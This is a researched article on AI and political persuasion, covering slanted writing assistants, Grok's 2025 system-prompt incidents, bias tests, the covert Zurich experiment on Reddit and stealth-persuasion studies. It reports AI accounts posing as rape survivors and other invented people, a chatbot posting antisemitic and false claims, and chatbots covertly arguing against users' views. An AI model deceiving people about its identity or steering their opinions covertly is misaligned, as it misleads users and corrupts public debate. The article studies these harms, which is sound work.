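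This limits what can be claimed about elections. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. To do that, an assistant would have to affect votes as well as survey answers, and the effect would have to last until polling day, after voters had heard from the other side.

### Are ordinary assistants this slanted?

Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to see what was possible. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough comparison with ordinary models. It used 212 political issues and thousands of writing requests from real chatbot conversations to test eight models available in November 2024, without telling them which side to take.

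GPT-4o-mini was overwhelmingly neutral on the impact of social media, the topic of the 2023 experiment. Every model leaned against the death penalty, with the share of texts opposing it 47 to 51 percentage points higher than the share in favour. For the 2023 assistant, the favoured side led by at least 80 points in complete sentences and at least 43 in sentences it finished for the participant. The numbers are only loosely comparable because one study counted whole texts and the other single sentences. Still, on at least one of the issues in the 2026 experiments, ordinary models already had a substantial, if weaker, slant in the direction that the researchers had built in.

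Newer models differ more from one another. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026) gave six models writing tasks in Swedish on 107 policy proposals before Sweden's election in September 2026. OpenAI's model mostly wrote balanced text on 77 of the proposals, while Grok 4.3 did so on only 9. The table shows some proposals on which Grok differed from the other models, on a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (in favour).

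| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |

The other five models supported adding a third legal gender about as strongly as repealing the existing gender law, although the two proposals have opposing aims. This is probably because of how the tasks were worded. A supposedly neutral prompt could ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a model that argues for the euro is then only following instructions. The scores are therefore poor evidence of any model's absolute position. The differences between models are more informative because all six had the same prompts. However, an LLM judge assigned the scores, and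 a planned check by human coders was unfinished. Swedes who ask different models for the same essay on migration may well get different arguments.

Both studies tested chat models that write whole texts, whereas the Cornell experiments used inline suggestions. Google Docs provides a much milder, documented case of value-laden suggestions in a widely used editor. In March 2022, Google announced that Docs would propose "more inclusive words or phrases", and the feature recommended alternatives to words such as "policeman" and "housewife". After complaints, Google told The Washington Times (2022) that it had paused these suggestions for review because they could correct too much or too little. The feature favoured one side of a dispute about language, but it openly proposed single words and did not argue for a policy.

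### When the assistant takes the writer's side

Ordinary assistants can also distort opinions without favouring either side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version based on the person's rating, notes or full paragraph, with no instruction to slant it. Participants could edit this version until it matched their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the texts. They preferred the AI version to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

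Readers who didn't know which texts involved AI thought the writers of the AI versions held more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and were more confident (by 7.8). The models had exaggerated each person's existing view. Across a population, this would make public debate look more polarised without moving the average left or right. The study shows that people approve text that misstates how strongly they feel, even when they have time to correct it. It did not measure whether the writers' own attitudes changed, so it does not show that ordinary assistants persuade their users.

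The AI versions also persuaded other readers slightly more than the human versions did, by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and there was no advantage where the AI had changed this little.

Warnings also failed in a follow-up with 669 writers. Those who saw a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme edited no more often than the others and were just as likely to prefer the AI text. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance had no significant effect either. A more effective method was to generate several versions and use models trained on readers' ratings to choose the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it also made the text seem less clear and confident, and the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI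 version fell from 59% to 49%.

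## Changes to the Grok chatbot's instructions in 2025

The slanted assistants in those experiments reached a few thousand participants. A company that runs a public chatbot can change what the chatbot writes for every user at once by editing the system prompt, without retraining the model. The best-documented example is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People on Musk's social network X tag @grok in a post, often to ask whether something is true, and the bot replies in public.

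*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (Czopek, 2025) describes four incidents from that year. In February, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a colleague and said the company had reversed the change. Edits in May and July had much stranger results.

### A question about baseball

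In the early hours of May 14, 2025, somebody altered the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. heise online reported in *Manipulation of the system prompt* that for several hours the bot's replies raised a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever the question. There is no evidence of such a genocide. Czopek found such replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. One user asked whether the details of a pitcher's pay were accurate, and the bot, without mentioning baseball, replied that the genocide claim was "highly debated".

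xAI blamed an unauthorised change that, in the statement IT-Online printed, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made it had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to block unreviewed edits and to have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

The system prompt accompanies every conversation, so a line about South Africa is present even when someone asks about baseball. Models usually ignore instructions that don't apply, but that depends on the wording, which xAI did not disclose. The version in circulation came from Grok, which wrote that its instructions demanded the topic "even if the query is unrelated". *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee* warns that a chatbot is an unreliable source on its own prompt. Grok may have been following an instruction to change the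 subject, as it described, or it may have applied a narrower instruction far too widely. A reviewer who read the prompt without testing it on unrelated questions could miss the second fault.

A system prompt can limit when an instruction applies. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a notice about US export controls from Claude Opus 5's system prompt. Under the notice, the model was to confirm certain events "if asked" and otherwise treat the matter like any other political topic.

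### Sixteen hours in July

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, the published prompt gained instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks. An account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists", and Grok wrote that people with such surnames "keep popping up" in left-wing activism. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

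xAI published an explanation a few days later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a software update had added a set of old instructions to the bot's prompt. xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, roughly 16 hours later. It traced the behaviour to three of the added lines, which told Grok

- that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply;
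- to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines led the bot to prioritize engaging replies over its other values and to reinforce any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech. xAI deleted the added instructions, reran the threads that had triggered the posts, and added monitoring and further checks before release. However, it kept some of the published wording. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"* (2025) quotes a later prompt that still allowed politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated with empirical evidence".

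### How lines about tone changed the content

None of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or any policy, but on the author-mixture account, a line about manner also changes which authors are likely. People who announce that they enjoy offending the politically correct hold a different mix of views from the general population. The phrase "just like a human" also pushes the model away from its default assistant persona, which would normally decline to join in.

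The instruction to match the post then makes the thread part of the persona. Suppose 1% of the people who might plausibly write a reply are bigots, and that the line about giving offence and a hateful thread each multiply the odds of such an author by ten. Either one alone raises the probability to about 9%, and both together raise it to about 50%. A prompt could therefore pass a test on ordinary posts and still fail badly on hateful ones.

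On July 9, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This explanation fits the answer about Hitler, which followed a leading question, but it fits other posts less well. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

### What xAI's account leaves open

xAI says it found the three lines through ablations, which means removing parts of a prompt and checking whether the behaviour stops. This is a sound way to find a cause, but the statement gives no results from the tests. It also doesn't explain who wrote the old instructions or when the bot had last used them. xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The update may well have been the trigger, but a model's training still affects how readily it will praise Hitler when a prompt encourages it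 to be offensive.

Before xAI's explanation appeared, Czopek linked the posts to the published edit about political incorrectness. *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* (2025) notes that this edit was separate from the instructions xAI blamed and came a day earlier. The two changes may have combined to cause the posts. An expert quoted by Czopek also suspected Grok's training on X posts, which is plausible but untested.

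The Decoder blamed Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model. It cited records of Grok 4's reasoning, in which the model searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on immigration, abortion and the Middle East. These records are good evidence that Musk's opinions influenced some answers, but they don't show that anyone intended the posts of July 8.

### Forty-one questions under successive prompts

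The New York Times measured the effect of the prompts in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* (2025), reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used. This is much better evidence than a collection of screenshots, because the questions stay the same while the prompt changes.

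By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. That is at least 21 questions to the right and about 14 to the left. These counts don't measure how far each answer moved, and a model's answers vary somewhat even when the prompt stays the same.

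Some individual answers changed greatly. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of neutral statistics. With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. In another case, Musk objected when the bot named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and promised a fix by morning. WBUR (2025) reports that the bot's new answer was low fertility rates.

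A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, so the prompts seem to account for most of the slant. Editing the prompts was also an imprecise way to steer the answers, since the edits moved a third of them in the opposite direction.

The Times tested Grok but not its readers, so its results are not evidence that the change in Grok's output changed readers' opinions. In the experiments where slanted text did shift attitudes, participants wrote with an assistant for several minutes, which is more involved than glancing at a reply on X.

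### Publishing the prompt

In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few large developers that published their system prompts, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025). Because xAI's prompts were public, journalists spotted the July edit within days, and the Times was able to rerun old versions.

The published prompts did not reveal the instructions that xAI blamed. Willison searched their history in July 2025 and did not find the line about offending people. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt went live. The collection was still online in 2026, when SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* listed it as a year old. But published prompts are a reliable check only if they match everything the software sends to the model.

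### Two tests of political even-handedness

A prompt that looks harmless can still produce slanted answers, so developers also test the answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

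The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models. Bias was greatest on charged questions, especially liberal ones. Amplifying the user's view is very close to the fault xAI described in July, so xAI could have caught it by rerunning a test like this after the update.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, for example, up to 1% of those could be biased.

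Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair came from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence.

| Model | Tested with a system prompt | Even-handed pairs |
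|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

Anthropic's own model did the grading, but GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of a sample. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

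Grok 4's 96% is compatible with the Times's reporting, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one when asked a direct question. Anthropic also tested single replies to short requests, while the July posts appeared in threads full of other people's remarks. Both companies' figures describe models from 2025, so they don't show how chatbots behave in late 2026.

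Critics object that neutrality has no agreed definition. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, complained that OpenAI never defines its key term. OpenAI's answer is to define bias operationally, as whatever its five categories detect. Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", and released its test so that others can criticise and improve it.

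This makes the results repeatable, but someone still has to decide what counts as fair. A model scores higher on Anthropic's test when it gives similarly strong evidence for both sides, so an accurate model could lose points on a question where the evidence strongly favors one side.

### The federal order on neutrality

The US government adopted its own definition of political neutrality two weeks after the MechaHitler posts. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order of July 23, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. It cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system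 prompt, so the order is stricter about hidden slant than disclosed slant.

The detailed guidance is milder. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the two principles but drops the reference to diversity. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report biased output. An agency may also request further evidence, including system prompts and the results of paired-prompt tests. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

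By late 2026, agencies were applying the order unevenly. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that took effect on October 19. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency had removed the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" after technology companies objected. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to keep answers factual, and the government may run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a stricter Pentagon memo, dated October 20, that called compliance with the original principles mandatory and supplied model contract language.

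These rules cover agency purchases but not a public bot's posts on X. Even government contractors have seven days under the new clause to report a change that materially increases bias, whereas the July instructions were live for 16 hours.

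## Invented identities in a Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Reddit that posed as people, unlike Grok, which posts on X under its own name. Some of these invented people claimed to have lived through what they wrote about.

The accounts posted on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million users where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose view changes, even in part, can award the commenter a "delta". The people who received the AI comments had not agreed to take part, and neither the moderators nor Reddit knew about the experiment until it was over. The researchers have remained anonymous and decided not to publish their results, but their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), still circulates.

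### How the accounts worked

The software discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models were given only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

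For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies. In the first two conditions, the candidates came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. An LLM judge compared them in a knockout tournament, and the winner was posted on the forum after a delay of ten minutes to three hours. The researchers say one of them checked every comment for harmful content.

In the prompt for guessing personal details, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent" and added that it need not worry about ethics or privacy, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows.

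404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces several of the comments. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape and described events from two decades earlier. Another criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The draft doesn't mention these identities, so it is unclear whether the researchers asked for them. The models could have invented them unprompted, because people arguing on a forum often draw on their own lives and a convincing imitation would too.

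### What the draft claimed about persuasion

The draft measures persuasion by the share of comments that won a delta.

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that the models were three to six times as persuasive as people, but the comparison is weak. They randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, but not to a comparable group of human writers. The figure for people covers direct replies of every quality, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts.

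The draft partly addresses this by comparing the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in a year. The generic condition had a higher rate than 98.7% of these users, and than 96.5% of those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. This is better evidence, but users choose which posts to answer, so they may have argued with people who were easier or harder to persuade than those the AI answered.

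The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If people who ignored the replies were more likely to delete their posts, this would raise the AI's success rate. It is unclear from the draft whether the human figure also excludes deleted posts. Even if none of the excluded posts had led to a delta, the overall AI rate would be about 6.6% (assuming three groups of equal size), still more than twice the human rate. The AI's advantage may therefore be real, but its size is very uncertain.

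A delta is also an imperfect measure of a changed mind. It records what someone was willing to acknowledge in public soon after reading an argument, and the researchers did not ask anyone for their opinion later. They also could not verify that every poster was human.

The comparison between the three AI conditions is more reliable because posts were randomly assigned to them. The rate was only 1.2 percentage points higher with personalisation, and with about 160 posts per group, chance could easily produce a difference of 8 points. The experiment therefore offers no good evidence that guessing people's personal details made the comments more persuasive. Fine-tuning on successful comments seems to have made them less persuasive, although this condition also used only one model instead of three.

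According to the draft, no user ever voiced a suspicion that the comments came from AI. However, Reddit's automatic filters "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, according to a reposted version of the 404 Media article. Shadowbanning normally means hiding an account's posts from everyone else. The filters look for spam, so they may have reacted to the accounts' behaviour and not to their writing.

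### What the comments contained

With Reddit's permission, the moderators released an archive of the AI comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them, posted by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads. They used Llama 3.3 70B to label each comment for references to identity, claims to authority, and agreement or disagreement with the person addressed.

In 67.2% of the comments, the account referred to an identity of the person it was addressing ("targeting", 46.1%), claimed one for itself ("adoption", 42.9%), or did both. The adopted identities included demographic groups, professions and experiences such as surviving abuse. Jaidka and Ahmed rely on earlier studies of the same forum for information about human comments.

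| Feature | AI comments | Human comments in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| First-person identity claim | 42.9% | No figure given |
| Appeal to personal experience | 64.7% | The most common claim to authority, but most comments make no such claim |
| Appeal to outside sources | 74.8% | Less common than appeals to experience |
| Disagreement or correction | 93.3% | About as common as agreement |
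| Agreement or concession | 72.6% | About as common as disagreement |

The AI accounts therefore claimed authority far more often than people usually do. They rarely cited formal qualifications (3.9%), which a sceptical reader might ask about and could check much more easily than a personal experience.

The high rate of disagreement is less informative than it seems because the forum requires every direct reply to challenge some part of the original post. Any account that followed this rule would disagree nearly all the time. The human comments also came from other threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed call a comparison within the same threads a priority for future work.

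The figure for targeting is probably too high. The researchers define targeting as referring to the identity of the person addressed, but their examples include a comment that mentions teenagers in a discussion of mental health diagnoses and another that counts because it mentions Abrahamic faiths. These mentions refer to the topic and may not refer to the reader. The researchers checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors, but they checked their labels for cognitive biases much more thoroughly.

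The tournament may help explain why so many comments claimed an identity. Suppose the judge always preferred a reply with a first-person claim. If 3.5% of candidates contained one, a set of 16 would have a 43% chance of including at least one, so about 43% of the posted comments would make such a claim. A small tendency in the models could therefore become a very common tactic on the forum without anyone planning it. This remains a guess, because nobody has published the losing candidates.

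No one knows whether the invented identities changed readers' minds. The archive doesn't record which model or condition produced each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed only the text, not which comments won deltas. Even a link between identity claims and deltas would be hard to interpret, because a claim to be an abuse survivor is most likely to appear in a thread about abuse, where people may respond differently anyway. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign readers to see the same argument with or without the claim.

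### Objections and defence

The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, and the moderators told the forum about the experiment on April 26. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said in a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal that they would have refused permission. One moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that the accounts had also broken Reddit's rule against deceptive impersonation. The moderators did not object to research in general. They contrasted the experiment with one in which OpenAI used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were, which involved no unwitting participants.

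Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, described it as one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried more about the forum, which works only if members trust that they are arguing with people.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study. They argued that telling people the comments came from AI would have made it unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify going ahead. They also said that people on this forum ask to hear opposing arguments. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes them as saying that none of the AI's comments advocated harmful positions.

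The first argument is the strongest, since people behave differently when they know they are being tested. But it justifies only hiding the use of AI, not inventing a rape survivor. The researchers could have instructed the models to argue without claiming any personal history. Checking each comment for harmful content doesn't answer the objection, because anyone who approved a comment written "as a Black man" knew the claim was false.

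The draft states that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But the university told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Within days, after Reddit had banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands", the university said the researchers had decided not to publish. It also said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. By late May, the researchers had apologised again and Reddit was doing more to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial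 Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

### When a machine must identify itself

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks among the systems covered. A system must also disclose that it is AI when asked. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

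A repeat of the Zurich experiment might still be exempt from having to disclose its use of AI. The Act excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the guidelines give the example of a study on whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one. Data protection law and research ethics still apply to such studies. The guidelines also exempt AI text that a person has properly reviewed and sent. A person checked the Zurich comments, but software posted them, so it is doubtful whether this exemption would cover them.

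This rule also doesn't cover someone who copies a chatbot's reply into a forum by hand, because the AI isn't interacting with the readers directly. A separate rule requires organisations to label AI text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't apply to private individuals acting non-professionally, or to text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The labelling rule for deepfakes covers only images, audio and video, so it doesn't apply to an invented person who exists only in writing.

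Providers must also build machine-readable marks into AI-generated text. For systems already on the market in August, this duty began on December 2, 2026. The marks can help software detect AI text, but a reader of a forum comment would not see them.

Article 5 of the Act bans some uses of AI, including purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Posing as a rape survivor is plainly deceptive, but it would be difficult to prove that changing someone's opinion in an online debate caused significant harm. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but left the existing bans in force and added two more from December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

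Besides Reddit's ban on deceptive impersonation, Jaidka and Ahmed cite OpenAI's usage policies of January 2025, which restrict false online engagement and require that people be told when they are interacting with an automated system. Neither stopped the experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Such misuse is hard for a developer to spot, because a request for a reply to a post about teachers' pay looks ordinary, and the false claim of consent made even the profiling look legitimate.

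Jaidka and Ahmed doubt that disclosure rules are enough and want independent auditors to examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible. Readers can learn from a label that an account is automated, but not which of its other claims are false.

### Fake people in influence campaigns

Covert political campaigns have used the same technique, and their operators have little reason to obey a disclosure rule. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a 2024 Reuters report that OpenAI had stopped five attempts to use its models for "deceptive activity". Such campaigns have used models to write comments and create fake personas, but some have attracted little attention.

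Unlike many influence campaigns, the Zurich accounts replied to people who had just asked for opposing arguments and were likely to read the responses. A new account that posts political messages to nobody in particular first has to find readers, however convincing its invented life story is. Known campaigns have had limited reach, but they are the ones that somebody caught, so they may not be typical of those that remain hidden.

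## Chatbots instructed to persuade

Two experiments from 2026 measured persuasion differently and got seemingly contradictory results. In one, chatbots instructed to change people's opinions did so better than champion debaters. In the other, people used a chatbot for eight weeks while it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy, and their opinions hardly changed. The first measured how well a chatbot persuades people who sit through its argument, while the result of the second also depended on how often the policy came up.

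### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

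All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, awarded to the best in each group. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, picked the ten positions themselves.

| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Average shift compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
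| Selected crowd workers | Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | A prompt to persuade by providing information | about 12.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It reduced the models' lead but did not remove it. Once Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for chance, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments matched the models' average. Of the participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

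In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children tried to persuade participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. But all the conversations were typed, and canvassers may do much better in person.

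### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the models' averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues shortened some models' messages to about 55 words and slowed them to about 92 seconds each, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. This is strong evidence that the advantage came from speed and quantity, but the test changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

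Much of the extra text consisted of claims presented as fact. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants' ratings also fit this account. When the models were restricted, ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by 6 or 7.

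The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of four to five. The restricted models made more than twice as many claims and were no more persuasive, so the debaters' individual claims must have been more persuasive, or the debaters must have persuaded people by some other means.

Experiments on conspiracy beliefs also suggest that including some evidence matters more than including a lot. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model that kept its messages as short as possible wrote about half as many words and was not detectably less persuasive. Only an instruction to argue without evidence clearly made the model less persuasive.

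In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, claims did not have to be true to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Little need for a persona

These results suggest that personalisation adds little to persuasion, as did an earlier study by several of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested 19 models on 707 political positions with 76,977 people. Simon (2026) summarises its main findings in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Prompts that asked for dense information worked well, and fine-tuning a model to persuade mattered more than using a bigger one. Adapting the argument to a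 person's attitudes and demographics made little difference. Personal details had also added almost nothing in the Reddit experiment.

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a single fixed message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found that neither conversation nor personalisation added much to one generic message. The two studies do agree that personalisation added little.

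Sounding human did not make the models more persuasive either. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the speed and length of the models' replies, participants rated the models 7.5 points more human-like but were less persuaded by them. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

An operator who wants to change opinions about policy therefore seems to need only a simple persona prompt that sets a stance and asks for plenty of supporting information. This may not hold outside typed conversations between strangers. People already trust a friend or family doctor more than a stranger, and none of these experiments tested whether a model could gain similar trust by inventing a life story.

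### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports an experiment much closer to ordinary use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a custom chatbot that argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic naturally arose, without revealing its aim;
- an unmodified chatbot;
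- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

The single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks with the stealth chatbot (0.034). These effects are equivalent to 21 and 1 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The result for the open conversation agrees with the experiments against debaters, since a chatbot that has someone's attention can move that person a long way. What the stealth condition adds is the chance that the conversation never happens. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had already divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. In simplified form:

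average effect on a population = effect per person reached × share of people reached

Suppose an open conversation moves each person who has one by 0.36 standard deviations, and 5% of a population has one. The average effect across the population is then 0.36 × 0.05, or 0.018 standard deviations. In a survey experiment the share is 100%, because researchers pay everyone to take part.

Under the same formula, the stealth result has two possible explanations. The average of 0.034 could mean that 9% of participants received the equivalent of one full persuasive conversation and the rest received nothing, or that every participant met arguments about a tenth as effective as such a conversation. In the first case, people who often discuss politics with a chatbot could be as easy to influence as survey participants. In the second, even they would be fairly safe from this kind of steering.

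### What the field experiment rules out

The stealth effect was small. If the three groups were equal in size and nobody adjusted for earlier attitudes, its margin of error would be about plus or minus 0.085. Even then, the true effect would probably be below 0.12, a third of the effect of one open conversation. This chatbot is therefore very unlikely to have a large effect on attitudes toward this policy.

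Results may differ for other topics. People can use a chatbot for eight weeks without bringing up economic policy, but they may ask repeatedly about their health, or about the candidates in the last week of a campaign. The stealth chatbot also steered the conversation only when users raised its subject. An operator could have a chatbot raise the subject itself, though users quickly notice clumsy steering, as they did with Grok's remarks about South Africa.

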